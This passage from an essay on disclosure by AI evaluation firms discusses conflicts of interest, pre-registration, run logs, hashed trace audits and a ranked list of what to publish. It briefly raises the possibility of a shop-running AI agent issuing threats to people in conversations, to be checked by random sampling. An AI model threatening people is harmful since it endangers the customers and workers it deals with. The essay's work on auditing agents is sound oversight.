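AI Evaluator Forum's later letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets stricter terms for outsiders who work inside AI companies. It calls for them to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the company. Andon Labs isn't known to have such a role, and it would struggle to qualify for one at Anthropic because it has sold the company private tests and could repeat only what was in the system card about Claude Mythos Preview.

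Medical journals have a much shorter form. On the standard one, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, authors list all support for the work itself, then their payments, shares and other relationships from the past 36 months. This covers money well but would not reveal that a firm had run an experiment ten times or coached the agent.

The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, the AI conference, has nearly the opposite strengths. Authors say whether they report error bars, give enough detail for others to repeat the work and include the instructions they gave to human participants. They also say whether the project used more computing than the published experiments, such as for failed attempts. They may answer no if they explain why. A startup that publishes on its own blog doesn't have to fill in either form, but it could copy the best questions from both.

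A startup can disclose its plan through pre-registration, which means publishing the question, measures and stopping rule before the experiment starts. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large trials that the US heart institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register trials in advance, only two did. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is still a good reason to want a startup's plan before its results.

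Governments have also begun to offer advice. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being as open as possible by default and letting other evaluators repeat the work where feasible.

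The Canadian advice allows exceptions, which UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises as sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Evaluators may withhold these to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of models' training data. The second reason could justify keeping Vending-Bench's code private, but not withholding the number of runs.

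California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 creates an audit duty. These 2026 state laws probably make little difference to the shop or the trading contest, because a firm that runs its own shop or contest isn't auditing a client. They could cover Andon Labs' private tests for laboratories, depending on how each law defines an audit.

### Where disclosure fails

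Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who could study it up close suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high.

Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a reason to exaggerate suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about it, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from about $3.70 to $7.70. One likely reason is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration.

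These advisers dealt with strangers in a laboratory and had no reputation to protect, whereas a startup like Andon Labs needs people to believe its next post. A later study, *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), is also more encouraging. It let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may do more good by influencing which contracts a firm accepts than by helping readers decide how far to discount a result.

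The jar experiment is also a reason to be careful about which answers to rely on. Readers can use a disclosure like "We started twelve runs and reported three" to estimate how much to correct the results, while "Anthropic is a client" leaves them to guess how large the correction should be.

A reader has to trust the firm's count of its runs, because a published statement can't reveal the ones it leaves out. A public log would make omissions harder. Before each experiment, the firm would record the date, the question, the models and the planned end, and later add the outcome or the reason for abandoning it. It could list confidential work only as "private test, four runs".

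A firm could still leave experiments out of the log. An outside accountant could look for them by comparing the log with the firm's bills for AI models. For example, if each run costs $500 and the firm has spent $60,000 on runs, it could have paid for 120. If the log lists only 50, the firm would have to explain the difference of 70 runs.

Another problem with publishing every trace is that traces contain details of other people's lives. The shop's traces include job interviews, phone calls with customers and messages about attendance. Luna's post named both of the shop's employees less than two weeks after the opening, and the press has since reported how often one worker was late. Removing names from months of messages would take a long time, and local people might still recognise a worker from the details.

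A random sample would be cheaper and nearly as useful. If an outsider reads n randomly chosen conversations and finds no threats, the highest rate of threats that is still plausible, p, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of 300 conversations contains no threats, a reader can be 95 per cent confident that threats occur in less than about 1 per cent of conversations. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a threat that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, and ruling out that rate would take about 150,000. But it would show what the agent does on an ordinary day, which popular stories leave out. An incident that happens on one day in ten has a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 30 days.

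The outsider would have to choose the days, and the firm must not be able to edit the traces first. The firm could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's trace as it goes along, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The code reveals nothing about the people in the trace. The outsider could read the traces for the chosen days under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts.

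Even complete and honest disclosure doesn't show that a result would hold elsewhere, which only a second experiment by somebody else can test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that tests of several agents together have even more sources of variation.

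Other teams are unlikely to lease a shop to repeat the whole experiment, but they could repeat part of it. If Andon Labs published the exact messages and policies from its simulation of the case of the worker who was late, with his identity removed, another team could rerun the test in a day. That team could also leave out the question about whether he was still a good fit, to see how much that hint mattered.

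All of this takes time from a team of about ten people. An alternative is to reduce the conflict of interest instead of describing it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start.

If the fund chose the evaluators, one laboratory could no longer punish Andon Labs by taking its business elsewhere. But the laboratories would still supply the money, and they might all prefer lenient tests. The fund also wouldn't reduce the temptation to entertain the public unless it paid for dull experiments and required firms to publish them.

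### What to publish first

UK AISI also passes on French advice that evaluators with limited time and money should begin with what matters to the decision people have to make. A reader deciding how far to trust a result gets the most value for the effort by following the same order.

1. Runs started, finished and reported. This takes one line per experiment and corrects the error that readers are least able to detect.
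2. Any right to review or block publication. One sentence is enough, and outsiders have almost no other way to find out.
3. Human interventions. Many of the messages are already in Slack, so the firm mostly has to collect them. A single hint can change the meaning of a headline, as it did with the dismissal.
4. Question, measures and stopping rule. Writing the plan takes perhaps an hour. It ranks below the interventions because a shop's plans will have to change as problems come up.
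5. How the firm found the incidents it quotes. Two sentences under each post would do.
6. Changes of model or harness. The firm should already have the dates, and readers need them to know which model they are judging.
7. Funders and clients. The answer is easy to write, but clients may object to it, and readers can't tell how large a correction to make.
8. Counterparties and what they knew. This matters enormously when the customers are trying to break the agent and much less when they are anonymous traders.
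9. Assets that the result could move. Collecting answers from investors takes time. Nof1 should put this near the top, because anyone who owned the coins or had bet on the winner could profit directly.
10. Who chose the models. Readers can usually see for themselves when an obvious rival is missing.
11. Full access to traces. This would be the most informative item of all, but protecting the people in them makes it by far the most expensive. The random sample should come first.
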